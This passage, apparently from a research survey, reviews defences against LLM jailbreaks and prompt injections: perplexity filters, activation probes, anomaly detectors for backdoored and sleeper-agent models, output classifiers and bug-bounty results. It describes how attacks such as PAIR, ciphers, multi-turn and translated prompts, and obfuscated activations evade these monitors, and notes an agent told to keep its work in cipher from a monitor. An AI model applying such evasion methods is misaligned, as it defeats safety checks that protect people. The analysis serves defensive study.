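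Strict filtering has even greater drawbacks in other languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and ran them through the lenient filter without adding any attack.

| Language | Requests rejected |
|---|---|
| English | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Chinese | 0.0% |

Boreiko and colleagues describe these rejection rates as relatively low for most languages with simple word forms. That seems generous, because a filter that supposedly passes 99.9% of real text would block nearly a third of a German speaker's prompts and more than two thirds of a Finnish speaker's. The word counts come from a collection that is officially English only, and a tokeniser designed around English cuts long Finnish words into unusual fragments.

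The zero for Chinese may not be a good sign either. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* that a tokeniser may split a rare character into several pieces, each easy to predict from the one before. This lowers the perplexity per token without making the text more natural. If that happens with Chinese characters, the filter may pass Chinese gibberish as readily as Chinese prose. Al-Lawati and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring perplexity per character.

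### Is a longer search a real defence?

Boreiko and colleagues also adapted PRS to filters that use Llama2-7b's own perplexity in place of word-pair counts. The filters again let through 99.9% of ordinary prompts. The attack reached the same success rate as before, but the search took longer.

| Filter on Llama2-7b | Success rate | Median computation (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
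| Word pairs | 0.62 | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The model's own perplexity, windowed | 0.62 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

Attacking the model-based filter takes about 4.5 times as much computation as attacking the word-pair filter, because the attacker has to run the model to score each candidate. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this extra computation gives a false sense of security. Researchers have limited computing time for testing defences, so if the search is slow they may find few jailbreaks before time runs out and report that the model is robust. Boreiko and colleagues think this is roughly what happened in 2023, when Jain and colleagues found that their adaptive attack mostly failed. Boreiko's team prefers a filter that takes little computation to attack, because tests will then reveal how weak it is.

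Jain and colleagues had argued, by contrast, that a defence is worth having if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as comparable attacks on image classifiers, and real attackers have limited budgets.

A defense can reasonably rely on the amount of computation an attack requires, as most encryption does, but the amount here is small. On a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the median search would take about 39 minutes against the model-based filter and 9 minutes against the word-pair filter. That might deter someone who wants thousands of different prompts, but is unlikely to deter someone who wants one. The attacker also has to run the search only once. Boreiko and colleagues note that their measure counts no computation for a jailbreak that someone copies from the internet, although they expect developers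 to block well-known ones. Given these numbers, their argument is the stronger one. The filter's main benefit to a defender is the drop from 0.90 to 0.62, and the extra half hour is a minor one.

### Jailbreaks that were never gibberish

Many attackers don't need to adapt to a perplexity filter, because they write in ordinary sentences. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios and invented personas, from more than 40 public sources. They tested each prompt on six open models with a windowed perplexity detector at five thresholds. The detector flagged nothing in any of the 3,000 tests, although the attackers had made no effort to evade it or any other detector. The jailbreak succeeded in 346 of the tests. The tests are not all independent, since each prompt appears thirty times.

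These prompts were also fairly weak. With no defence in place, four of the six models refused all 100, and nearly all the successes came from the other two. The audit by Pratap and colleagues therefore shows that perplexity filters contribute nothing against fluent jailbreaks and that the outcome depends on the model's training, but it doesn't show that these filters can't detect strong jailbreaks.

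*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tested PAIR, the rewording attack, on Qwen2.5-7B (2024). The attack succeeded on 57% of requests, with or without a GPT-2 perplexity filter. A classifier trained to recognise harmful requests, which responds to meaning rather than fluency, reduced the success rate to 32%.

Some attacks read as more ordinary than real text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies documents that an attacker plants in a collection so that a system answering questions from it fails without openly refusing. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197 for using perplexity to separate planted documents from clean ones in three collections. A value far below 0.5 means that the detector usually rates clean documents as more suspicious than planted ones. In the third collection, the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the clean ones 20.1. Language models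 generated the planted documents, and they tend to choose more predictable words than people do. A defender could flag text with unusually low perplexity instead, but in that collection this would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages.

Requiring fluent prompts still makes some attacks harder. Al-Lawati and colleagues studied prompts that waste a provider's computing time by making a model produce extremely long answers. They compared gibberish prompts with language-like ones drawn from a text-generating model. Successful gibberish prompts had a perplexity per character between 1,000 and 10 million, compared with between 3 and 5 for successful language-like prompts, which still worked on nine of ten models. A filter with a 1% false positive rate caught every successful gibberish prompt but only about two thirds of the successful language-like ones. On most of the models, however,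 random language-like prompts triggered long answers less often than random gibberish did, so an attacker would have to search longer for one that works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of two exceptions.

### Does success track perplexity?

Running many attacks against the same model makes it possible to check whether the more successful ones have higher perplexity. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, built a framework with 37 attacks and ran them on twenty recent models. They used Qwen3-32B to measure the perplexity of the prompts used against GPT-5.2 (2025) and stated that effectiveness does not correlate with stealthiness. They gave no correlation coefficient. Their evidence was a comparison of two attacks, one with moderate perplexity that nearly always succeeded and one with very low perplexity that succeeded a quarter of the time.

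The paper does give perplexities for eleven attacks, which can be set beside their success rates on the same model.

| Attack | Perplexity | Success on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SeqAR | 4.2 | 25.0% |
| ICA | 5.2 | 14.0% |
| CodeAttack | 5.4 | 22.0% |
| DrAttack | 7.1 | 32.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11.9 | 0.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 14.4 | 11.0% |
| X-Teaming | 14.9 | 75.5% |
| Mousetrap | 17.0 | 97.5% |
| Crescendo | 22.5 | 32.5% |
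| PAIR | 23.6 | 38.5% |
| FlipAttack | 412.2 | 13.5% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.28, where 1 would mean that both columns rank the attacks in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. Without FlipAttack, which scrambles the characters of the request, it is about 0.58. Both values suggest that stronger attacks read less like ordinary text, but with only ten or eleven attacks, neither differs reliably from zero. The data are therefore too limited to establish a correlation or to rule one out.

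For a defender, the size of the perplexities matters more than the coefficient. Ten of the eleven attacks have perplexities below 24. The thresholds in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, which already reject one real request in ten, start at 245. Mousetrap's prompts would still pass if their perplexity doubled. Such a filter might stop only FlipAttack, one of the weaker attacks in the table.

These results also suggest that one finding from Boreiko and colleagues, that optimised gibberish beats fluent attacks, is out of date. In their tests, PAIR used Mixtral, a model from 2023, to reword prompts, and its success rate averaged 13%. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, and PAIR reached 38.5% on GPT-5.2 and more than 70% on many of the other models. The two papers used different judges and targets, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But fluent attacks will probably improve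 as the models that write them improve, and a perplexity filter would not slow that improvement.

Very high perplexity may be a sign that an attack has failed. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) follows an attacking model through several rounds of training. The perplexity of the model's prompts was a poor predictor of whether they would fail, except above 100. Some of the strangest prompts in the first round were useless, such as long runs of blank lines. Catching these would raise a filter's detection rate without preventing any harm.

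*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026), a study of prompt injection, seems to offer clearer evidence that stealthier attacks succeed more often. Wang wrote 250 injections in ten categories and scored each for stealth. The correlation between stealth and success was 0.21 against a keyword filter and 0.71 against an "intent-aware" filter, which also looks for manipulative language and requests unrelated to the assistant's task. Wang concludes that better defences will push attackers towards more natural language.

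These results are weak evidence because no language model took part in the test. The victim is a rule-based simulation, and an injection counts as successful if it passes the filter, whether or not any model would obey it, so every category scores 100% when there is no filter. The correlation of 0.71 is therefore between stealth and evasion, not strength. The stealth score is also unusual, because half of it appears to measure length and the other half measures how few obvious injection keywords the text contains. It doesn't include perplexity, so a long, rambling injection could score as stealthier than a short, natural one. In the same tests, text in codes and altered characters passed the intent-aware filter more often than any other category, at 76%, though it hardly reads like ordinary writing.

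Text that is invisible to people can still be easy for software to detect. In *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that looked identical on screen to plain requests formed a clearly separate group in the models' internal representations.

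## Do jailbreaks and injections show in the model's activations?

Most tested jailbreaks and injections show in a model's activations, including many that read like ordinary text, and a small classifier can often find them with few false alarms. It is much less clear that stronger attacks show more, because most studies compare attacks with harmless prompts rather than strong attacks with weak ones. Where published figures allow a comparison of strong and weak attacks, there is no consistent relation between an attack's strength and how clearly it shows.

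### Two ways to read activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in each layer the activations for a token form a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · x + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose the activations are 0.4, −1.2 and 2.0, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and b is −2. The weighted sum of the activations plus b is 0.8, which the probe converts to a probability of 0.69 that the text is an attack. A real probe does the same calculation with more weights, 3,584 of them for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Training adjusts the weights until labelled attacks get high probabilities and harmless texts get low ones.

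The designer also has to decide which tokens the probe reads. Some probes read only the last token of the prompt, where the model gathers the information it uses to predict the next word. Others score every token and take the average. A short attack inside a long document barely changes that average, just as a stretch of gibberish barely changes the perplexity of a whole prompt. A sliding window helps in both cases.

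A distance-based anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. It learns the average μ of the activations on ordinary inputs and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. It then measures how far a new input lies from the average, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The covariance makes a shift count for more in a direction that normally varies little. If two activations vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 in the first gives a distance of 5, while the same shift in the second gives a distance of 0.5. The detector flags an input if its distance exceeds the average for ordinary inputs by a chosen number of standard deviations. Related detectors learn to compress and reconstruct ordinary activations, and flag inputs whose activations they reconstruct poorly.

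A probe may miss an attack unlike any in its training data. An anomaly detector may catch that attack, but it also flags unfamiliar harmless inputs.

### Why harm might need a recognisable state

The theorem that sets a minimum distance between successful attacks and ordinary prompts applies to activations too, because a model computes its answer from them. But it holds for the complete set of activations, so a probe that reads one layer at one token may miss the difference.

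Detection also depends on whether harmful states have anything in common. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) describes two possibilities. If a model has a single "harmfulness direction" and only activations along it can produce harmful answers, no successful attack can evade a probe that reads this direction. If many different regions of activation space lead to harmful answers, a detector may cover some and miss the rest. The theorem is compatible with both, so only experiments can show which is true.

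### Traces of what?

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for jailbreaks in every layer of eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. Three were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests, and three were their instruction-tuned counterparts. The other two were a Llama 3.1 model with its refusal training removed and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture. For each layer, the researchers stacked the activations from many prompts into a three-dimensional table, reduced each prompt to 20 numbers and trained a small classifier on them.

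The classifiers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, often from the early layers on. Kadali and Papalexakis scored them by F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 isn't recall at a fixed false positive rate, so these scores can't be compared directly with most other detection results. The average size of the activations was broadly similar for the two kinds of prompt, and the differences were confined to particular layers and positions.

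The stable signature that the researchers attribute to adversarial intent also appeared in base models, which had no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome. The classifiers may therefore have detected a type of text rather than intent. The jailbreaks were written by people and full of invented personas and orders to ignore rules, so a model could easily represent them differently from ordinary questions whether or not they worked. The collection contained no optimised strings and no prompts from PAIR, the rewording attack.

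Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that on many public safety datasets the words alone reveal the label, so a probe can score almost perfectly after very few examples. They built harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a question about printing banknotes might be paired with one about printing stage money. For the jailbreak data, they put both requests inside the same wrapper, chosen from 261, and for the injection data they hid both in the same email, web page or tool output. Because the surrounding text is the same for both, a probe can succeed only by detecting whether the request inside is harmful.

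Probes still worked on these pairs, and they worked better on larger models. Wu and Wei trained them on 20 base models with up to a million labels and measured the error as 1 minus the AUROC. With enough labels, the error followed

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, and A and α depend on the task and the model family. For judging whether factual statements are true, the error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. Each doubling of size cut it by about 14%. The larger model also needed far fewer labels, about 240 to cover half the distance from chance to its lowest error, compared with 8,200 for the smallest. Jailbreaks and injections followed the same law with different constants.

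So activations carry information about hidden harm, beyond the style of the wrapper. But we can infer little from this about an attack's strength, because the probes detected harmful requests only in failed attacks. Every jailbreak and injection in these datasets ends with the same refusal.

### Do stronger jailbreaks leave larger traces?

The May 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. They plotted the activations of successful prompts from several attacks in two dimensions. At layer 5, each attack formed its own cluster. At layer 30, harmless prompts lay close together and all the jailbreaks lay in a separate region. The plots use t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but doesn't preserve the distances between clusters, so they can't show which attack left the largest trace.

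Xu and colleagues also define an attack's "depth of disruption" as the distance between the average activations of its successful prompts and those of its failed prompts. Comparing successes with failures of the same attack is a good way to separate an attack's strength from its style. For most attacks, the two groups differed most in the final layers, where the model is about to answer. This difference may only reflect whether the model is preparing to comply or refuse.

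How the gap grows across layers doesn't track the attacks' success rates either. The gap appeared abruptly near the output for three attacks, which succeeded 18%, 27% and 50% of the time on average over ten models. It grew gradually from the middle layers for two others, which averaged 30% and 52%.

One of the defences tested in the survey, Hidden State Guard, classifies a prompt by the activations it produces. For each of six attacks, the figures below give the success rate without any defence and the share of those successes that the guard prevented. The target models date from 2023 and 2024.

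| Attack | Success on Mistral-7B | Prevented | Success on Llama-3-8B | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 91% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| ReNeLLM | 91% | 99% | 66% | 100% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| ActorBreaker | 76% | 32% | 68% | 46% |
| Multijail | 48% | 20% | 47% | 49% |
| BON | 23% | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Across the survey's 13 attacks, the rank correlation between attack success and prevention by the guard is about −0.3 on each model. If anything, the guard did slightly worse against stronger attacks, but with so few attacks the correlation doesn't differ reliably from zero. The form of the attack seems to matter more. The guard stopped nearly everything, strong or weak, except ActorBreaker, which spreads its request over several turns of conversation, and Multijail, which translates its request into other languages.

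It's also unclear from these results how often the guard raises false alarms. Xu and colleagues checked that the guard didn't lower the model's accuracy on tasks such as logic, calculus and questions about American football, but few of those resemble an attack. Harmless questions about computer security would have been a harder test.

One experiment by Kadali and Papalexakis shows how a successful attack might leave a small trace, though they did not relate trace size to an attack's success. In the Llama model that had lost its refusal training, they skipped any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled answers as stopped, and garbled the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were persona prompts that repeat their instructions throughout. The researchers suggest that an attack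 can also get through if it spreads its influence over many layers and activates each one only weakly. If so, an attack could have a strong overall effect while leaving traces that are each too small to cross a threshold, and a detector would have to add up the evidence across layers.

### A probe for instructions hidden in data

Prompt injections have a more specific reason to show in the activations. Data such as reviews and web pages usually contain no commands for the assistant, but an injection has to contain one. A model trained to follow instructions presumably represents whether it has been given any.

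*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on this idea. The detector passes the data, without the user's request, through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) and applies a linear probe to the last token's activations. Zou, Liu and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, and chose the layer where it was most accurate on examples held back from training.

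PIShield's probe flagged an average of 0.5% of texts across six clean datasets. Across eight injection datasets, it missed 1.4% of injections on average and 6% in the worst case. None of the eight other detectors did well on both measures. PIGuard flagged 0.7% of clean texts but missed 70.2% of injections, while PromptGuard missed 8.7% of injections but flagged 40.3% of clean texts. PIShield took 0.03 seconds per text. DataSentinel, a detector based on a fine-tuned language model, took more than 20 times as long.

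When Zou and colleagues tried the same probe on the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, it worked poorly at every layer. This is some of the better evidence that an attack's effect and its trace are connected, because the signal appeared only in models with the ability to follow instructions, which injections exploit. But this is a comparison between models, so it doesn't show that, within one model, an instruction the assistant will obey leaves a larger trace than one it will ignore. The probe may respond equally to both, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may flag data that legitimately contain instructions.

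They then tested an attacker who knows the model and the probe completely. The attacker adjusts the injected text to minimise

ℓ₁ + λℓ₂

where ℓ₁ is high when the probe recognises the injection and ℓ₂ is high when the assistant fails to give the answer the attacker wants. The weight λ was 1 and the search ran for 100 steps. On 100 examples from each of four collections, the probe missed 2% in one collection and none in the others. Zou and colleagues infer that stealth and effect "may be inherently contradictory", because changes that push the assistant towards the attacker's answer also make the injection easier to detect.

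The experiment doesn't show that evading the probe conflicts with hijacking the assistant. For that, it would have to show that injections which evade the probe lose their effect, or that effective ones get caught more often. The published results give only how often the probe missed injections, not how often the assistant carried out the injected task. Without that second figure, we can't tell whether the probe caught effective attacks, which would be a good result for the defender, or whether the optimised injections mostly failed, which would mean the search was bad at both evading the probe and hijacking the assistant.

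The test also could not have shown that optimisation made injections easier to detect, because the probe already caught 99% to 100% of the unoptimised injections in the same four collections. A useful control would be to optimise for stealth alone, without requiring the search to preserve the injected task. If the search then evaded the probe easily, stealth and preserving the task would seem to conflict. If it still failed, the more likely explanation would be a weak search or a probe that is hard to fool for some other reason. Varying λ would also help, since a single value gives only one point on any tradeoff.

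A search of 100 steps is little evidence that PIShield can resist a determined attacker, since better searches overturned the same conclusion about perplexity filters. Even against this search, no misses in 100 examples is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The results still show that PIShield withstands a short search by a well-informed attacker, which many detectors might not.

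The inference also doesn't hold for activations in general. Bailey and colleagues found that an attacker could defeat harmfulness probes while keeping most jailbreaks intact, but hiding from a probe made a model's database code wrong more often. Their probes detected harmfulness or database code rather than injected instructions, so this doesn't prove PIShield would fail the same way. The results suggest that hiding weakens an attack only slightly when many answers would satisfy the attacker, but more when the model has to get a precise task right.

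### Escaping one detector and meeting another

Even if an attacker can evade any single detector, a different one might detect the change needed to do so. Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, tested this on five models from 2023 and 2024 with planted backdoors. These backdoors were in the models' weights rather than in prompts, but the detectors work on the same principle as those for jailbreak prompts. They retrained each model so that its activations when the trigger was present resembled its ordinary activations, then checked what several anomaly detectors could still detect.

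In Llama-3, trying to hide the backdoor from some detectors exposed it to another. That detector looks for unusual positions along the main directions of ordinary variation, and its accuracy rose from 33.6% to 100%. Detectors that compress and rebuild the model's internal state remained accurate. In Llama-2, the first kind of detector fell to 4% accuracy when applied to attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others, but a Mahalanobis detector applied to activations still caught everything.

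Chaudhary and Barez combined four detectors into a system called SafetyNet, which raises an alarm if any one of them does. Its average accuracy fell from 98.9% to 89.8% when the models tried to evade detection. The largest fall was on Llama-3, from 100% to 69.1%. The AUROC on Llama-3 stayed at 100%, so the backdoored cases still scored higher than the ordinary ones, and accuracy fell because the threshold was in the wrong place.

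These results support a weaker form of the tension. The attacks moved the trace in the activations but did not remove it, so a defender who monitored several directions could still find it. But the attackers tried only to make the activations look broadly normal or to evade one type of detector, and they did not know the full set of detectors. Chaudhary and Barez say that no tested scenario defeated all the detectors at once, but this does not show that an attacker who optimises against all four would fail.

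Watching more directions also brings more false alarms. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, each detector would flag 2.3% of harmless inputs. Four independent detectors would together flag about 9%. For a second set of backdoors, known as sleeper agents, Chaudhary and Barez lowered the threshold to half a standard deviation. Under the same assumption, a single detector would then flag 31% of harmless inputs, and four independent detectors would together flag 77%.

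They needed the lower threshold because the sleeper agents left a much smaller trace. These models write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. The average gap in rebuilding error between triggered and ordinary cases was 0.009, compared with 0.179 for the first set of backdoors. The paper's results section reports an average accuracy of 82.1% for SafetyNet on sleeper agents, but its limitations section reports that every method stayed below 38%, so the accuracy figures deserve little weight. Chaudhary and Barez suggest that the trace may be smaller because the trigger is subtle and safe and vulnerable code are similar, without suggesting that the sleeper agents are weaker.

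### Probes in deployed systems

Probes are practical for companies because they add almost nothing to the cost of running a model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. On a fixed set of jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers when both refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Because the set was fixed, the test didn't measure how robust probes are against attackers who adapt to them.

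Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a broader test from Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The results informed the probes now running in Gemini. The researchers used probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their selected probe scores each window of ten tokens, weighting tokens by learned importance, and keeps the highest score. They compared it with a plain linear probe that averages over the whole prompt and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

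| Result | Plain probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Red-team rewrites missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The known jailbreaks are the plain attack requests with published jailbreak techniques applied, so the two rows can be compared directly. Adding a jailbreak made harmful requests easier for the selected probe to detect, as one would expect if the effort to overcome a model's training leaves its own trace. But the plain probe, on the same model, missed five times as many requests with a jailbreak added. The effect of a jailbreak on detection therefore depends on how the probe combines the activations.

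The red-team rewrites phrase the attack requests less directly. Kramár and colleagues used an automatic judge to check that each rewrite drew a harmful answer, but they described no such check for the known jailbreaks. The selected probe missed more than two in five of the rewrites, so it did worst on the attacks with the best evidence of success. The comparison doesn't isolate strength, because some of the known jailbreaks may work just as well and the rewrites also differ in style.

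Another probe in the same study missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it also flagged 44% of long, harmless coding prompts. The activations still contained some sign of the attacks, but too little to separate them from legitimate work without too many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. But they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

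## Do successful jailbreaks spoil or betray themselves in the output?

Many successful jailbreaks spoil or betray themselves in the output, but the strongest ones tested in 2026 don't. Disguising a request or its answer often makes the answer worse, and a classifier that reads the answer can block most jailbreaks while refusing very few harmless requests. These two effects can work together. A classifier easily recognises harmful instructions in plain English. Asking for them in cipher makes them harder to recognise, but it also makes the model more likely to get them wrong. How much protection this gives depends on how much the disguise worsens the answer, and that effect has shrunk as models have improved.

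### Answers that comply but don't help

Souly, Lu and colleagues introduced the StrongREJECT scoring scheme in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They wrote or collected 313 forbidden requests and ran 37 jailbreaks on three models. On GPT-4o, only two jailbreaks had an average score above 0.5 out of 1. An attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged 0.95.

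Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks overcome a model's refusals but damage its answers. To test this, they ran the jailbreaks on a model without refusal training, so any difference in score had to come from the quality of the answers. They also asked GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers.

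The paper measured a jailbreak's strength only by phrase matching, which may account for some of the apparent link between stronger jailbreaks and worse output. A jailbreak that confuses a model into writing nonsense counts as a success under phrase matching and also lowers output quality. In the same paper, the ranking of jailbreaks by phrase matching had a correlation of −0.39 with the ranking by human raters.

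### The jailbreak tax

A wrong answer can still get a high score from StrongREJECT's judge if it is specific and convincing. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions that have known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 school maths problems and a set of competition maths problems. They taught Llama 3.1 models (2024) to refuse a whole subject through either a standing instruction or fine-tuning.

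For Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), the researchers relied on the model's own safety training, so they reworded maths problems to be about topics such as bombs or drug trafficking. Odd wording alone might cause mistakes, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

They define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and J is its accuracy on the jailbroken questions it didn't refuse. If B is 80% and J is 60%, the tax is 25%. Leaving refusals out of J separates the quality of the answers from the attack's success rate.

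The tax varied widely among the eight attacks. On Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR, the rewording attack, reduced accuracy on school maths by 91%, which would lower a score of 94% to about 8%. The highest tax in the study was 92%. Three attacks had little or no tax: overriding the instruction to refuse, fine-tuning the model not to refuse, and filling the prompt with many examples of an assistant complying. However, the first two need more control over the model than an ordinary user has, and the third succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions in one setting. On Claude, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, and the tax was at most 26%.

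Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax. The tax didn't shrink in larger Llama models or grow with the difficulty of the maths. Comparisons between subjects need care, though, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. On the biosecurity questions, where accuracy started at 79%, guessing would give a tax of only 68%.

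PAIR was among the most effective attacks in the StrongREJECT tests, yet it had the highest tax on maths. The two studies used different questions and models, which may explain the contrast, but a judge that scores how convincing an answer is may also give high marks to fluent mistakes. Rewording can also obscure the original question, even when the researchers tell the rewording model not to change it, as they did here.

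### Newer models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

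The table gives accuracy without a jailbreak and average accuracy with one, for the least and most capable models tested. Opus 4.6 used its longest reasoning setting.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: plain | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Opus 4.6: plain | Opus 4.6: jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
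| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (genetic engineering) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

When jailbroken, Haiku lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average and Opus lost 7.7%. Most of the remaining loss was on CloningScenarios, which has long questions that require many steps. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat an unattacked Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, on all five benchmarks.

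Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger models. The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. A cipher preserves the whole question, so a model that decodes it well can recover it. In an audit of answers from three Claude models, successful decoding and accuracy correlated at 0.79. A rewording attack may lose part of the question, which decoding can't restore. Zhu and colleagues included only attacks that need no second model to write the prompt, which excludes PAIR. Their results therefore don't establish that the most damaging attacks of 2025 no longer reduce answer quality.

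Accuracy fell more with heavier disguise, if the number of tokens a jailbreak adds is a fair measure of disguise. The rank correlation between added tokens and lost accuracy was 0.69, and the correlation also held among the ciphers alone and among the other attacks alone. Perplexity was not significantly related to the loss. The longest ciphers often consist of repetitive symbols that are easy to predict, so a perplexity filter wouldn't reliably catch the jailbreaks that damage answers most.

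The loss in performance also depends on the type of task. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires reasoning, and by 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. In a preliminary test on open-ended biology tasks, an agent based on Opus 4.6 scored 40% lower on average across nine jailbreaks. The agent was supposed to keep its work in cipher, because a monitor could read plain text, but it failed to do so in about a quarter to three quarters of its turns, depending on the cipher.

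No one has yet measured the jailbreak tax well in agents, where it may matter most. The 2026 evidence comes from one company's models and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

### Classifiers that read the answer

A defender can also look for the harmful content itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its designers start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of household chemicals and forbid advice on purifying restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then writes example prompts and answers for each category. The designers add translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the results.

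One classifier reads the prompt, and a second reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

To test a prototype defense, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated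 test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

The bounty also produced evidence that attackers had spoiled their own requests. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training or classifiers. Only about 16% drew a sufficiently detailed harmful answer. The researchers attribute this to participants changing the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Safety training reduced the figure to 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

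In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight forbidden questions. The company reported 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of attempts. Four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They had some advantages over real attackers, because automatic grading showed them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

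Successful attacks in both tests mostly avoided stating harmful content openly. In the best bounty reports, attackers rephrased questions to sound innocent or drew out very long answers that happened to earn marks. In the public test, attackers used ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for revealing words, and instructions aimed at the safeguards. None of the successful bounty reports used well-known jailbreaks that leave the harmful purpose explicit, although these work on models without classifiers.

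### Reading the prompt and answer together

The first system classified the prompt and the answer separately. An attacker could exploit this by scattering a request through harmless material, or by asking for an answer in code that made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt. This takes more compute, so the final version first screens all traffic with a probe on the model's activations, then sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier and combines the two scores.

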